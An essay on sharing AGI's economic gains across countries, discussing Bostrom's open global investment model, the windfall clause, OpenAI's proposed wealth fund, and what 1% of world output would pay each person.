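Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a model that builds on existing institutions. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate safety and promise not to seize the companies. This is fairly close to the present situation, since investors in many countries can already buy shares in Alphabet or Meta.

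Bostrom's main argument for letting foreigners buy shares in AI companies is that it is feasible. Courts have long experience of company law and property rights, whereas a treaty organisation would be new and might take years to set up. Private investors would provide most of the money. AI companies would probably prefer new shareholders to a rival international project. Such a project, with staff from nearly 200 countries, would also struggle to keep its models safe from spies. Powerful foreigners who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose sabotage. Bostrom does not expect foreign shareholding to make China abandon its own AI projects, though he thinks it might make them less urgent.

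Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide. For a project that all Americans owned equally, it would be about 0.96, because the other 95.8% of humanity would own nothing. Open investment is less unequal by this measure, but both figures describe extreme inequality, whereas an equal payment to everyone on Earth would have a coefficient of 0.

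The most obvious objection is that people without savings would get nothing. If AI shares rose a hundredfold, a $10,000 investment would become $1 million, and a $5 investment would become $500. Bostrom replies that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for the poor, and that governments would spend some of the tax on AI profits on public services. Buying shares would work well for Norway, which has a huge investment fund. Malawi would have to borrow to buy them, and do so early, because once investors expect abundance, share prices will reflect it and late buyers will miss most of the gains.

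The host state could also take the companies over, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom suggests several defences, including treaties, data centres abroad that other countries could seize in return, and remote switches. For example, nine countries might each hold a digital key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them sent a regular signal. Six countries would have to stop signalling to shut the centres down. Such switches might deter a seizure, but they would also let foreign states check and punish what the American government did. That would make the plan a form of global governance, and the American government might refuse it for that reason.

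Owning shares in a company may bring little control over it, because companies can separate profits from votes. Bostrom gives the example of a company with two classes of shares, one with a single vote per share and the other with 1,000. If the founders owned 1% of the company through the 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held single-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. In large American companies, three asset managers already control about a quarter of the votes on behalf of their customers. Bostrom compares these managers to elected representatives, but this overstates investors' control over them, since investors can move their money but cannot vote the managers out.

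The host country also taxes profits before foreign shareholders receive them. If it taxed profits at 20% and dividends at 30%, a foreign shareholder would keep $56 of every $100 of profit on their shares. Bostrom acknowledges that other countries might get better terms from a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation.

He presents the model as imperfect and asks critics to compare it with realistic alternatives. It compares well with a project that one government owns, but it can reach people in every country only if somebody else buys shares for the poorest, which nobody is required to do.

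### The windfall clause and OpenAI's wealth fund

The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would commit AI companies, rather than investors, to sharing their gains. A company would promise now to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, perhaps a noticeable fraction of world output. Making the promise costs the company almost nothing, because such profits are unlikely, and it improves the company's reputation. A trust or an international body could then distribute the money.

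Suppose the threshold is 1% of world output, about $1.28 trillion, and the company gives away half of any profit above it. A company with profits of $2 trillion would give $360 billion, or about $44 for each person alive. Two companies with profits of $1.2 trillion each would give nothing, even though their combined profits were higher. A clause like this protects best against a single dominant company. If several companies shared the market, it would need a lower threshold or one that applied to their combined profits.

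A company may also regret its promise once large sums are at stake. OpenAI originally limited investors' returns, with everything above the limit to go to its nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the company planned to drop the limit to attract investors, and it did so later that year. A binding contract would be harder to escape, but enforcing it would depend on the courts of the company's home country, whose government might prefer to tax the windfall itself.

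An OpenAI paper from April 2026 makes a different proposal, a public wealth fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the paper as "early and exploratory". According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and would give every citizen a stake, including people who own no shares. The returns would go directly to citizens.

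Such a fund solves the problem of people without savings, but only inside one country. Alaska has long paid its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, but people in neighboring Canada don't receive it. The technology news site The Decoder notes that OpenAI's paper is mostly about the United States, although it says solutions must ultimately be global. The paper also doesn't specify how governments and companies would finance the fund. An international version could pay people everywhere, but governments or companies would have to give it shares or the money to buy them.

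### What 1% of world output would buy

The world economy will produce a little over $128 trillion in 2026, according to IMF forecasts in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). With 8.2 billion people, a figure from World Report Now's *GDP, current US$*, the sum is

0.01 × $128 trillion / 8.2 billion ≈ $156 per person per year

Sharing 1% of world output equally would pay each person about $156 a year today, and about $1,560 after a tenfold rise in output with the same population. The poorest people live on roughly $800 a year, so the first payment would raise their income by a fifth and the second would almost triple it, but neither would let anyone stop working. To pay everyone $40,000 a year from 1% of output, the world economy would have to grow to about 256 times its current size.

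The money goes much further if only the poor receive it. About 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and 1% of today's world output would give each of them around $1,800 a year. Relieving world poverty would therefore already take only a small share of output, and poverty continues because the people with the money do not pay. Growth from AI would make it easier for them to pay, but they could still choose not to.

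National governments are the obvious collectors because they already have tax offices. Suppose each pays 1% of its country's output into a common fund, which pays every person in the world equally. The United States would contribute about $326 billion and Americans would get back about $54 billion, for a net cost of around $270 billion, or 0.8% of American output. China would roughly break even because its output per person is close to the world average. India and nearly all of Africa would gain.

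A net cost of 0.8% is slightly more than the UN's target for foreign aid, 0.7% of national income. Only five of 31 rich countries exceeded that target in 2023.

The United States could save that 0.8% by leaving. To keep it in, the other members would need to threaten it with a larger loss, perhaps by imposing tariffs or withholding chipmaking machines. That might work today, if the members acted together, because the American economy depends heavily on trade. It would work less well if AI and robots later let the country make nearly everything it needed, which is also when its contribution would matter most. If the world economy grew tenfold and the American share rose to 75%, an American departure would cut everyone else's payment from about $1,560 to about $400. The global minimum tax on companies has already shown how much one member can demand. After Washington withdrew its support in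 2025, other countries kept the tax but agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules.

Other ways of collecting the money have similar problems. Companies can avoid a tax agreed between countries by moving to one that has not joined. The countries that supply chips and chip-making machines could add a fee to every sale, but several of them rely on the United States for their defence. A world authority could tax directly and stop a state from leaving, but giving one body that much power would be dangerous.

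Members could make the arrangement more durable by building up the fund early and spreading its assets across many countries. A state that left would then stop contributing but could seize only the fund's assets on its territory. This would offer little protection against the United States, though, if most of the fund's wealth were in American AI companies.

### Cheap goods, gifts and enforceable claims

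People in poor countries could benefit from AI because it makes goods cheaper, because someone gives them money, or because they have an enforceable right to money.

Gains that spread through lower prices need the least governance. When several AI companies compete, much of the gain goes to their customers as lower prices, wherever the customers live. A nurse in Malawi, for example, can benefit from an excellent free AI medical adviser without any treaty. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that a billion people already use ChatGPT. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open models. Dennis and colleagues accept that deliberate benefit sharing may be redundant if this continues.

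But trade brings people only what they can afford. Advice, software and designs for medicines may become nearly free, while land, energy and metals stay scarce. Countries also need exports to pay for imports, and a country may have less to sell if AI takes over the work of its call centres and garment factories. The supplier's government can also cut off trade. In early 2025, people in Russia and Iran could not officially use ChatGPT.

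Gifts need no binding rules either, and they could become very large. Bostrom imagines humanity settling space and one slightly generous person ending up with 1,000 galaxies. Giving away 0.1% of them would provide everyone alive with ten solar systems. He does not rely on this, since people may behave differently after such a change. The same share would achieve less on Earth. Even if world output rose fiftyfold, 0.1% of it would pay each person about $780 a year, roughly what the poorest live on now. Donors would have to give a larger share or give only to the poor, and a new government could stop its country's gifts at any time. It could also stop the foreign payments in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a slowdown.

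An enforceable claim is the only one of the three that people could safely plan their lives around. Some such claims can exist without global governance. A Malawian who owned shares in an American company could sue it in an American court, and so could a trust that held a windfall contract. But neither claim would stop Congress from changing the law or taxing the payments away.

A few countries could protect their share of the gains from AI on their own. The Netherlands and Taiwan make things that AI companies cannot yet do without, so they can bargain for a share and withhold supplies if they don't get it. Malawi can't do that, and as people's labour loses its value, fewer countries will be able to. The rest can have a secure income from AI only if binding rules require rich states to pay and penalise those that stop.

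Safety rules would not automatically share the gains from AI between countries. The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres for decades without sending any money to poorer countries such as Malawi. Poorer countries have the best chance of getting payments written into an agreement while the leading states still need their minerals, markets or signatures.
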